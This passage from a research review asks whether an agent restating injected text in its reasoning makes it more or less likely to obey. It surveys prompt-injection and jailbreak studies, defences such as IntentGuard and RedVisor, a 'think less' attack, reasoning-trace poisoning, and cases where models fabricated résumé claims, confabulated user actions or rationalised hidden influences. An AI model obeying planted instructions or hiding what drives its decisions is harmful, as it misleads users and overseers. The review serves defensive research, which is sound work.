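The results are compatible because thinking seems to protect a model when it allows a fresh start. In the running-sum task, a thinking model could calculate each turn from scratch, and the traces suggest that it did. In the drafts experiment, the task made the model work through the wrong text, which gave it a complete argument to return to.

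Two more results fit this view. Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck their earlier totals at every turn. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and often made new mistakes during the recheck. Cheng and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to start over whenever it judged a draft incorrect. Its score on one set of competition problems rose from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it reached with no draft. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

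Nam and colleagues found little evidence that difficulty explains the contrast. A model might rely more on a solution it sees when it can't solve the problem itself, but a model's initial accuracy on a question was only weakly related to its accuracy after it had seen wrong answers.

Most agents can't use the fresh start as a general defence. The agent in the mustard example was sent to the page to get the recipe, so it has to read the text that contains the attack.

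### Whether the model's own words weigh more

The drafts in Cheng and colleagues' study were in the user's message, and they still misled the models, so the effect doesn't require the model to have written the text. It could still be stronger when the text appears to be the model's own, as it does in a restatement.

Nam and colleagues compared the influence of the user with that of the model's own earlier replies in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In spatial mathematics, accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the error came from the user and 37% when it came from the model. In coding, a single suggestion from the user did more harm than five earlier mistakes by the model (45% against 36%). On controversial claims, the user had less influence. The models abandoned their usual position 28% of the time when one of their earlier replies appeared to have taken the opposite side,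 and 18% of the time when the user took it. Apparent authorship had no consistent effect across these tasks.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from outside. The benchmark measures this gap as the "self-correction blind spot", which averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A model that finds an error after this prompt evidently already had the ability to find it, so a model's own words may carry extra weight partly because the model is less likely to start checking them.

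A pure copying account does not easily explain the results of Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents partway through a planning task, just after the agents had saved a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In some runs they added a user message that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The new model then got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after an empty message of the same length. In other runs they edited the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the saved plan. This edit reduced success from 50% to 44%.

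The correct value was visible both times, so both edits should have helped if models mainly repeated what they could see. One explanation is that the model used the history to work out what remained to be done, and had no reason to revisit a step recorded as complete. This explanation is uncertain because the two edits also differ in other ways, including who seems to be speaking.

If this view is right, the effect of a restatement depends on what it implies about the state of the work. "I need to add mustard" leaves a task open, so the natural continuation is to do it. "I have already added mustard" also mentions mustard, but it might lead the model to leave mustard off the list.

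### A document's tone in the agent's reasoning

Continuation may also carry over a way of reasoning. Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, had a language model rewrite one of the five documents an agent would retrieve. The hesitant version presented settled facts as poorly sourced and in need of checking, while the overconfident version presented them as beyond question. Neither version contained instructions for the agent, and both kept the original names and dates.

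Agents built on GPT-4.1 read the hesitant version while answering questions that required several facts. The simplest agent used 4,300 tokens instead of 2,100, and an agent that reviews its own answers used nearly three times more tokens than before. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 84% to 83% for the simplest agent. Agents built on Qwen3-32B read the overconfident version while judging whether claims were true. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 55%, and they used slightly fewer tokens.

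These figures warrant caution. The abstract mentions up to 4.4 times as many reasoning steps, but the results tables don't show this. The paper describes a confidence score as falling below zero, although the score's definition keeps it between 0 and 1. The implementation appendix still contains placeholder text.

Zhou and Wang's interpretation, that the facts are unchanged and the agent imitates the tone, is also doubtful. A statement that the evidence for a birth date is incomplete is itself a factual claim, and checking further is a sensible response to it. A better test would put the hesitant wording around details unrelated to the question. If the agent still became hesitant, imitation would be the more likely cause.

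*Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers independent evidence that context can change how a model reasons. Models continuing from the same opening reasoning checked their own work less often and less effectively when they were also given a long additional input. So a document can affect how carefully a model reasons even if it contains no instruction for the model to restate.

### From innocent errors to hostile instructions

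Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers, whereas a prompt injection is meant to trigger an action. Cheng and colleagues think the two are close enough to raise the risk that attackers could exploit the pull of a misleading solution. *Pigeonholing* gives this some support, since it found the effect in opinions as well as sums. So does *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), which kept the question fixed and varied how a Llama 3.1 model had behaved just before it. The model tended to repeat its earlier behaviour, strongly for refusing requests and telling users what they wanted to hear, but weakly for making up facts. Following an injected instruction is probably more like the first two, so experiments on factual errors could understate the carryover.

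The analogy is also weaker because the model has to give some answer to a question, right or wrong, while an injected instruction often requires a step that the task never called for. If continuation is the main mechanism, restating should help an attacker most when the instruction resembles a natural next step. For example, an instruction to add a jar of mustard fits easily into a shopping list, but an order to change the user's password doesn't fit into a recipe.

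Developers also train models to resist injected instructions, and a restatement might trigger that training. Models can learn some resistance to planted errors as well. Small models that Nam and colleagues trained on conversations containing deliberate mistakes did much better after a history containing errors than models with standard training. But a model ordinarily has to notice that something has gone wrong before it can recover, and it may never notice a harmless-looking addition to a list. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on step-by-step tasks, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models without thinking, but they had no such advantage on a pattern-matching task.

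The largest gap in these experiments is that none kept a hostile instruction on the page and compared runs with and without a copy of it in the reasoning. They show that text in the context can make a model's output more like that text, but the page can have this effect before anyone restates it. How much influence the restatement adds has not been measured.

The copying view holds that nearness and repetition matter, so it predicts that even a verbatim copy in the attacker's voice should increase compliance, and that several copies should increase it more than one. Role confusion gives little reason to expect either result. Self-conditioning can reinforce refusal as well as compliance. The Llama model that had just refused was more likely to refuse again, so notes that repeat the instruction in order to reject it should make later steps more resistant.

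## The view that restating untrusted text helps a model reject it

Restating untrusted text could be a defence if notes that reject an instruction make later steps more resistant to it. An injected instruction usually sits among material the user wants, and a model that never separates the two may follow the instruction without checking it against the user's request. If the model instead writes, "The page asks for mustard, but the user only wants what the soup needs," then the instruction, its source and the conflict are all in the context, where every later step can take them into account.

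The most direct support comes from a small experiment in *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ordinary tasks with instructions injected into the accompanying text. Without a defence, the models followed the injected instructions 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the type of attack. When the researchers added a correct analysis of the injection to the context before the model answered, the rate fell to 0% for every model and all five types of attack.

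Liu and colleagues conclude that the models could already reject attacks but failed to detect them. However, the researchers knew where the injections were and supplied the right verdict. The experiment therefore shows how models behave once a correct warning is in the context, but does not measure how often they would write one themselves.

### Reasoning models compared with other models

If models often reach the right verdict unaided, reasoning models should resist injections better than other models. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with three related models that don't reason, using 35 automated tests. On average, attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against the others. The differences for particular types of attack were much larger:

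| Type of attack | Number of tests | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malicious web code | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Role-play as a model without rules | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial text at the end of a prompt | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Automated multi-step jailbreak | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |

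Most of these tests are jailbreaks or harmful requests, in which the user is the attacker. On the six prompt injection tests, the Llama and Qwen reasoning models did 14 points better than their non-reasoning counterparts, while DeepSeek-R1 did about the same as DeepSeek-V3. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two Llama models differ in size (49 and 70 billion parameters) and the Qwen model without reasoning is a coding specialist.

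*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* gives a counterexample to the idea that reasoning exposes an injection. It is a qualitative study of one hiring scenario and one pair of Qwen3 30B models, and it reports no success rates. Both models recommended the strongest of three candidates when the résumés were clean, but switched to the weakest after a hidden instruction to recommend him was added to his résumé.

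The model without reasoning invented technical experience for the applicant, which a recruiter could have checked. The reasoning model planned in its trace how to make him look good, then argued that a native German speaker would fit in best at a company in Mannheim. This was more persuasive because it started from a true fact. In a harder version, the hidden text asked the models to present weaknesses as strengths. The reasoning model even followed the order to praise a poor grade, which the other model left out, but its letter included the phrase "reframed as", which revealed the manipulation. This single case shows that a model can restate an injected order at length while working out how to carry it out, though it can't show how common this is.

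Switching thinking on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) did this with Qwen-Flash, using two attacks on each of four groups of agent tasks. Thinking raised the attack success rate in seven of the eight comparisons. For a plain-language attack on banking tasks, the rate doubled from 33% to 66%. The paper attributes this to reasoning making the model better at carrying out complex injected goals but not at spotting them.

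*Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) offers weak evidence that thinking helps a model resist injected instructions. Attacks on one model succeeded in 7 of 24 runs without thinking and 4 of 23 with it. The evidence is weak because these totals combine a pilot in which thinking appeared helpful with a follow-up in which it appeared slightly harmful.

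Jia and colleagues offer a reason why results might be mixed. They estimated how much of the variation in outcomes is already determined when the model reads the injection. With sampling settings matched, turning thinking on lowered that share by 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 46). More of the decision then takes place during the reasoning, which can lead the model either to reject the instruction or to follow it.

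Results for newer models don't show a clear benefit from thinking either. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. With thinking on and safeguards off, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded. With safeguards on, the rate was 0.5% with thinking and zero without it. That gap is too small to show that thinking does harm, but most of the protection clearly came from the safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, so that test can't measure what the model's reasoning contributes.

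### More computation before the answer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a much more consistent benefit from additional reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they tested the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In one test, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page to which the researchers had added instructions to output a certain word instead. In most settings, attack success fell to zero as the model spent more computation on reasoning. The same happened when the model read a series of web results with the added instructions in the last one.

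In arithmetic tests, however, some attacks first became more successful as reasoning increased from a very low level, then less successful. An attacker might, for example, want the correct answer multiplied by seven, which a model that barely reasons can't work out. The Qwen-Flash results may have a similar explanation, if thinking made that model better able to complete the attacker's task but no more likely to reject it. Extra reasoning also did little against reworded requests for harmful information, where it was often unclear whether an answer would break the rules.

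If a defence depends on a model's reasoning, attackers have an incentive to suppress that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, in which the attacker's text tries to make the model cut its reasoning short. They combined it with 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable than o1-preview.

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can resist attacks only if it separates its context into data and instructions of different authority, rules for handling conflicts exist, and the model knows those rules and can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They say that their results concern only the last of these abilities, which limits what the results show about restatement. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt even marked the attacker's text with tags and told the model to ignore it. A model prone to role confusion could therefore reason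 for longer and still be wrong about who was speaking.

Two later papers suggest that the benefit depends on the model and on the attacker. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can benefit too, but that more reasoning consistently made the models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning. None of these studies separated the effect of restatement from the effects of everything else in a longer trace.

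### Listing instructions and checking their origin

Some defences make a model restate instructions on purpose. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called IntentGuard, which has the model list the instructions it intends to follow. Software then checks where each one came from. An instruction the model has read and ignored, such as a professor's homework directions in an email, should not trigger an alarm.

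The model's reasoning begins with prefilled text saying that it will repeat the instructions it needs to follow. When the model outputs the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with a sentence that makes the model refine its list of instructions. The prompt also contains a worked example in which a malicious instruction is missing from the first list but appears in the final one. This teaches the model to update the list if it later decides to follow an instruction it had left out.

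The software then compares each listed instruction with the original input. It slides a window half the length of the instruction across the text and scores each window's word overlap with the instruction from 0 to 1. Windows that score at least 0.7 count as the instruction's origin. If an origin overlaps with untrusted text, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks the suspicious passage and runs the model again.

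Kang and colleagues tested the masking version on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. In the adaptive attack, another language model kept rewriting the injection to get past the defence, taking the target's reasoning into account.

| Benchmark and model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, IntentGuard | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, IntentGuard |
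|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 46.8% | 4.3% | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20b | 49.1% | 5.1% | 73.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 46.2% | 5.2% | 100% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20b | 48.3% | 6.1% | 72.6% | 10.9% |

The defence raised no false alarms on clean tasks. It lowered task performance only on Mind2Web with Qwen3-32B, where the success rate on clean tasks fell from 84% to 81%. PromptArmor, which asks a separate copy of the model to find injections, did much worse against adaptive attacks, with a 66% attack success rate for Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo.

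These results are strong, but they don't show that restating an instruction makes a model less willing to follow it. Under IntentGuard, the model can plan to obey the attacker as long as it includes the attacker's instruction in its list. The protection comes from tracing and masking the instruction's source. The main comparison has no condition in which the model lists its instructions but the software masks nothing, so the effect of listing alone is unknown.

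The list is also incomplete. Under adaptive attack on AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B followed 30.2% of all the instructions it received from users and attackers. This includes 19.3% that it had listed and 10.9% that it hadn't, so the list omitted more than a third of the instructions the model followed. Some of the omitted instructions were presumably the user's own, which would be harmless. But the model can evidently follow instructions it hasn't listed, which is what an attacker needs it to do.

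Kang and colleagues treat every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, so the user would have to mark a to-do list in an email as trusted before an agent could work through it.

### Writing an analysis before the answer

The complete RedVisor system is designed to generate the kind of correct analysis that worked well in the first experiment. Liu and colleagues attached an adapter, a small trainable network with about 70 million parameters, to the top of an existing model. With the adapter on, the model checks the numbered sentences of the outside text. For each suspicious sentence, it writes the number, a short quotation, the type of attack and a reason for the judgement. The software then switches the adapter off and adds an instruction to stop the security analysis and answer the user. The original model continues from there, with the analysis still in its context.

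In this design, the model restates hostile text just before answering, where the copying view predicts it will do the most damage. Yet attack success fell to between 0% and 7% across the three models and five types of attack.

The tests without the trained adapter are more informative about restatement. When the original models wrote their own analyses, attack success fell by only 4 to 22 percentage points. Llama-3-8B still followed 42% of the simplest injections, compared with 58% when it wrote no analysis. The original models' analyses also located the injected text poorly, scoring 0.12 to 0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the true passage. The trained versions scored 0.78 to 1.00, and their more accurate analyses reduced attack success much more.

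Current models are much better than these models at many tasks, so their unaided analyses may be better too. But reasoning doesn't automatically improve detection. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) asked models to classify prompts as attacks or harmless, with thinking on and off. With thinking on, every model scored worse on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. However, the thinking budgets were small, and classifying a prompt is easier to do at a glance than finding one bad sentence in a long page.

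RedVisor had little effect on ordinary tasks. Llama-3-8B scored 85.8% on a test of general helpfulness with RedVisor, compared with 87.3% without it. Writing the analysis takes extra time, although RedVisor avoids reading the input twice.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that searches for text to make the adapter report no injection. It made the analyses less accurate, but raised average attack success by only one to three percentage points, to between 4% and 7%. They suggest that text altered to fool the adapter is too garbled to work as an instruction. Another attack targeted the underlying model and ignored the adapter. Neither attack targeted both at once, as a determined attacker would want to do.

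Liu and colleagues put the directions for the security analysis in the first user message because, in the system prompt, they tended to "bleed" into the answer and keep the model analysing. So a warning's influence can last too long as well as fade too soon.

### Training models to judge each instruction

In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason in a fixed sequence before answering. The model first lists every instruction in the context without judging any of them. It then decides whether each one violates the system prompt and gives a reason. Finally, it states which instructions it will follow and which it will refuse. GPT-4.1 wrote the injected instructions and the example reasoning. The training data also included clean examples to keep the models from refusing too much.

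The researchers also trained the same models on the same examples with the reasoning removed, so that the models learned only the right answers and not how to write out their judgements. The original models resisted an average of 12.4% of attacks placed in outside data to draw them away from their task. Training without reasoning raised this to 60.1%, and training with reasoning raised it to 93.4%. The gap between the two training methods was largest for an attack that moves gradually from the topic of the document to the injected instruction. Models trained without reasoning resisted that attack 15.1% of the time, and models trained with it 87.7%.

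Across direct and indirect attacks, the full method resisted 92.5% of attempts to change the model's behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to obtain harmful output. Its average score in a test of general usefulness was 82.9%, slightly above those of the other defences. Answers are slower because the model has to write its reasoning each time.

This is good evidence that training on explicit judgements helps. It is less clear that the benefit comes from writing them out when deciding, because the example reasoning used in training also identifies the hostile instruction and explains why it is hostile. Models trained without reasoning had to learn this from the correct answer alone. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training a model with the reasoning and then preventing it from writing any during the test. The main tests also used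 existing attacks, none of them adapted to corrupt the model's list or its verdicts. *ReasAlign* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model learns to identify instructions that conflict with the user's task and then continue with that task.

In *Know Thy Enemy*, the model judges whether an instruction fits the system prompt. This works when an injected instruction is unrelated to the model's job, but a shopping assistant's system prompt probably wouldn't forbid the mustard request, which is about a shopping list. A model could restate the request, find no violation and add the mustard. To refuse, it would have to consider that the instruction came from the page, not the user.

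### Reasoning that names the source and still complies

Some reasoning traces in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* show that knowing the source of untrusted text isn't enough for a model to reject it either. The researchers planted text on copies of popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time on average across six models, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

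In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting negative restaurant reviews when it found several identical ones that seemed designed to send it to another site. It wrote in its reasoning that they didn't appear to be legitimate, told the user, and completed as much of the task as it could. This is the best kind of example for the view that restating untrusted text helps a model reject it.

The same model failed on the same kind of task when the planted text was disguised as an administrator's policy notice. The model reasoned that the notice was blocking the full reviews and that it had to accept some terms to read them, so it clicked. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake while looking for a deadline in an email. It quoted the planted note, concluded that the button must reveal the hidden content, and clicked it.

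In their traces, both models correctly attributed the planted text to the page or the email, not to the user or their own reasoning. But they mistook it for a fact about how the website worked, so clicking seemed to be a step in the user's task. A model can therefore follow planted text even when it correctly identifies the source.

Two runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same thing more clearly. The task, page and injection were the same, and only the random seed differed. In one run the model decided to click the link "as instructed by the page". In the other it called the link a distraction that it should ignore. The attack succeeded in the first run, even though that trace named the source more explicitly.

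Models can also reject an instruction without mentioning it. GPT-5 scrolled past the fake policy notice four times while looking for discount codes, never referred to it, and reported that it had found no codes. Because the researchers selected these traces as examples, the traces can't show how often each pattern occurs or whether the written judgement caused the decision. They do show that an attributed restatement isn't always safe and that a model can be safe without writing one.

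Restating untrusted text helps a model reject it only if the restatement says where the instruction came from and concludes that the source has no right to give it, and both parts keep influencing the model until it acts. For example, "The page says to add mustard" only identifies the source. "The page says to add mustard, but the user didn't ask for it, so I'll leave it out" meets the full condition, provided that the model doesn't later reverse this decision.

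One weakness is that the model may change its mind between an early verdict and its final action. Kang and colleagues observed that adaptive attacks often worked by getting the model to alter its reasoning partway through without disclosing the new plan. In their tests, attack success was about 30% when they asked for the list only at the start of the reasoning, below 20% when they asked only at the end, and below 10% when they did both.

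A model can also stand by its judgment that a text is wrong and still be influenced by it. In the experiments on contextual drag, some models did worse after reading a wrong solution even when they had judged it to be wrong. By contrast, the models in Liu and colleagues' first experiment ignored every injection that came with a correct analysis. One difference is that a wrong solution is about the problem the model still has to solve, while those injections asked for something unrelated to the task, such as printing a random string, so the model could ignore them without losing anything.

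This suggests a sharper test than comparing runs with and without a restatement. An experimenter could keep the words "the page says to add mustard" in every trace and vary only whether a rejection, a neutral remark of the same length, or an acceptance follows. If the hopeful view is right, attack success should be lower after a rejection than after the neutral remark. If it is just as low after the neutral remark, the benefit would come from naming the source, and the Gemini and DeepSeek traces would be unrepresentative.

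## The view that the trace reports an influence already at work

The fourth view holds that the line about mustard on the page shifts the model's internal state while the model is reading. The hidden states computed at that point remain available to every later token, so the model could already tend to add mustard before it writes any reasoning. That tendency then produces both the note about mustard and the mustard on the list. On this view, deleting the note or writing one in should change little. In the invented table, attack success would be 10% with or without the restatement while the page was present, and 0% either way once the page was gone. The attack success rate should also stay the same whether an experimenter follows "the page says to add mustard" with a rejection, a neutral remark or an acceptance.

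### Decisions that come before the reasoning

This view can be right only if a model can settle on an action before reasoning about it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. The classifiers used only the hidden state just before the first reasoning token and scored above 0.9 on AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

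The researchers then pushed the hidden states towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none. The reasoning often justified the new decision. When a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

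One result fits the view less well. Pushing Qwen3-4B towards a tool call worked 62% of the time with thinking on and 29% with thinking off, in the same test. If reasoning only reported a decision, turning it off shouldn't halve the success rate. But the researchers kept pushing while the model generated text, so the gap may exist because the model wrote more with thinking on and was therefore pushed more.

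In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) took correct answers from five small models without special reasoning training and replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Misleading reasoning had a larger effect, changing more than half of each model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, where reasoning added least to accuracy. So a model can have an answer ready before it reasons and still change it because of what the trace says, which means that an early decision doesn't show that a restatement is harmless.

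Some decisions also form late. Cox and colleagues' early predictions scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose decision to intervene was barely predictable before it reasoned (0.66, against 0.63 from the text alone) and almost fully predictable afterwards (0.98). The decision of a classifier that answered without reasoning was already almost fully predictable at the earlier point (0.997).

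In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied something closer to planted text by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They kept only the traces that never mentioned the hint. A classifier that read hidden states before any reasoning predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano did from the whole trace. They could also identify the hinted option from hidden states at the start and end of the reasoning, but barely from those in the middle. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, a source can influence the reasoning both early and late without the model restating it.

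### Source evaluation with thinking on and off

An influence that takes hold during reading should persist when thinking is turned off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested this with statistics that couldn't be true. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave figures for a quantity such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. In the key condition, an analyst disagreed with everyone else, described a sound method, and reported a confidence interval far too narrow for a sample of 2,400 accounts.

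Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average figure from the other sources that gave one. If the others average 80% and the analyst says 50%, an estimate of 65% scores 0.5.

All six models in the study identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when asked to review the analyst's claim on its own, but in the chat they gave it nearly as much weight as a valid one. Across all three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

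Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B could run with thinking on or off. Pradhan and Goley report that, for each of these models in both modes, the analyst's influence differed by no more than 0.03 between impossible and valid statistics. Another of their tables gives a difference of 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on, so the true difference may be larger than 0.03. In Qwen3 32B, a sound-looking method with valid statistics raised the analyst's influence by 0.11 with thinking off and 0.24 with thinking on. In the Claude models, thinking changed this increase by no more than 0.05.

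Noting the problem in the trace often made no difference. In the customer-retention chats, the Claude models questioned the impossible statistics in 15% to 29% of their traces, and in those cases they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time.

To locate the weakness, Pradhan and Goley made Qwen3 32B answer without reasoning. They disrupted its representation of the analyst's description, then restored it one layer at a time to see where the influence returned. Valid and impossible statistics followed nearly the same path through the network. They conclude that the weakness is present before reasoning begins. They add that the early representation is enough to produce the error but may not drive the answer after long reasoning.

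The trace could still matter. The comparison shows that the error doesn't require reasoning, but the researchers never edited a trace to see whether the estimate changed. Using probes, they also found that the internal signal separating sound methods from unsuitable ones weakened during reasoning, from 0.83 to 0.64 in Qwen3 32B. If that signal fades while the analyst's influence persists, the model may be drawing on its notes or rereading the source. The experiment concerns how much a model trusts a claim, and obeying a planted instruction may work differently.

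### False reasoning learned in training

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, found that a trace can go badly wrong without affecting the answer. They trained a Qwen 32B model on a dataset that included poisoned examples, each with an ordinary question, a clean answer, and reasoning that switched partway through to a different problem. In one set, the reasoning moved from factorials to products of Fibonacci numbers, and other examples led on to two more number sequences.

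With the most poisoned examples, 63.75% of the traces on 400 test questions ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of the answers addressed a wrong problem. In one run, the reasoning jumped to another problem three times, and the answer section then returned directly to the original factorial. Foerster and colleagues found explicit debate about the mismatch in only 17 of 680 cases.

The change usually came at the marker that opens the answer. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate false reasoning with the marker for thinking and correct reasoning with the marker for answering. They had also introduced the false reasoning with an invented marker. Adding that marker to the start of the answer section raised the share of poisoned answers from 14% to 19.25%.

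These results resemble what the fourth view predicts for an edited trace, but the training may have caused them. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that pairing false reasoning with clean answers should teach a model to ignore the false part. The experiment shows that a model can give an answer that doesn't follow from its trace, but not how often this happens in a model with ordinary training.

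Poisoned training also differs from text read at run time. The attacker changes the weights before the victim uses the model, by supplying a dataset or a finished model. The question itself then triggers the false reasoning in any conversation. A hostile web page doesn't change the weights and affects only the contexts that contain it or text derived from it. The model can also repeat the page's text in its reasoning and refer back to it later. Foerster and colleagues' test questions contained no such source text, so their results can't separate the influence of a source from that of its restatement.

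### A concept inserted into the model's activations

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, the paper with the antibiotic haiku, Yang Ou created an upstream influence directly. Ou recorded a model's hidden states as it prepared to write a haiku about one concept, such as a quark. Ou then removed a component shared across prompts and added the rest to the model's hidden states at the end of a different request, such as one for a haiku about a cellphone. The intervention ended before the model began to write.

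Ou tested eight pairs of concepts on each of six models. When told to repeat the request word for word, the models gave the inserted concept in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and concept pair. Four models produced final haikus that Ou could score reliably, and 99% of those haikus were about the inserted concept. Ou then tried warning the models by naming the true topic, telling them to reread the request, or just saying that something was off. No warning restored the true topic in more than 4% of answers, though up to 13% covered both topics.

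This fits the fourth view because the cause was in place before the first word of reasoning, and the trace misreported it. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 29% of the traces written after a warning contained a made-up user action, such as a correction or a change of mind. Even when a model's repetition of the request touched on the true topic, its haiku failed to follow that topic in 83 of 90 warned cases. Ou also found that blocking the model's attention to the true topic didn't stop the haiku from following the inserted one.

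But the model also developed the inserted concept over hundreds of tokens of reasoning and defended it against the warning, which is why Ou calls reasoning an amplifier. In a small trial, a related model without reasoning training showed the effect only weakly. This is hard to explain if reasoning only reports an influence, although the difference in training could also account for it. Ou didn't remove or replace the traces, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

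The result may not carry over to prompt injection. Ou inserted the concept into the models' activations, so they had no hostile text to quote. An attacker would need access to those activations to do the same. All six were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A control on one of the 7-billion-parameter models suggests that written text is easier to correct. When Ou replaced the insertion with a written request for the same concept and kept the warning that named another topic, the model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases. An injected instruction on a web page is also written text, so a correction might work much better against it than against Ou's insertion.

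### Results that would refute the view

The fourth view fails if either difference in the mustard table is clearly not zero, meaning that restating the instruction raises or lowers attack success.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a similar method to separate a hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Let $x$ be a question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint. The model writes trace $c$ without the hint and trace $c_h$ with it, and $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

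$$\text{Direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{Indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

In the mustard table, the direct effect is the difference down the left column and the indirect effect is the difference along the bottom row. Reporting only these two effects would leave out the extra 9 points that appear when the page and the restatement are both present, so a test of the fourth view also needs the top row.

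Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the trace had a measurable effect in all three small models on all three tests. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, and in Qwen3-32B the trace made the hinted answer less likely. Macar and colleagues found that hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often and so may have reconsidered less, which is one way a trace might carry a hint it never mentions. These results count against the idea that the whole trace is inert, but they don't settle whether a restatement has any effect, because none of these traces restated the hint.

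Whether a restatement only reports an earlier influence or adds to it may depend on its form. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, sentences about the model's survival had almost no effect on its decision, even when the researchers kept the idea out of the rest of the trace. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. By analogy, "the page says to add mustard" could only report an earlier influence, while "I need to add mustard" could make the action more likely.

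Jia and colleagues found that when a model thinks before answering, less of the outcome is settled at the point when it reads an injection. This also counts against a strong version of the view, because something in the reasoning must then affect the result, though it needn't be a restatement.

A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret. Handwritten insertions may not fit the surrounding reasoning, and *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given a finished trace tend to read off its stated answer without working through the steps again. An experimenter could therefore remove the mustard note from the middle of a trace and see no change because the finished shopping list at the end still included mustard.

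Small samples could also hide an effect. If attack success is about 10% in both conditions, the measured difference has a margin of error of about ±2.6 percentage points even with 1,000 runs of each.

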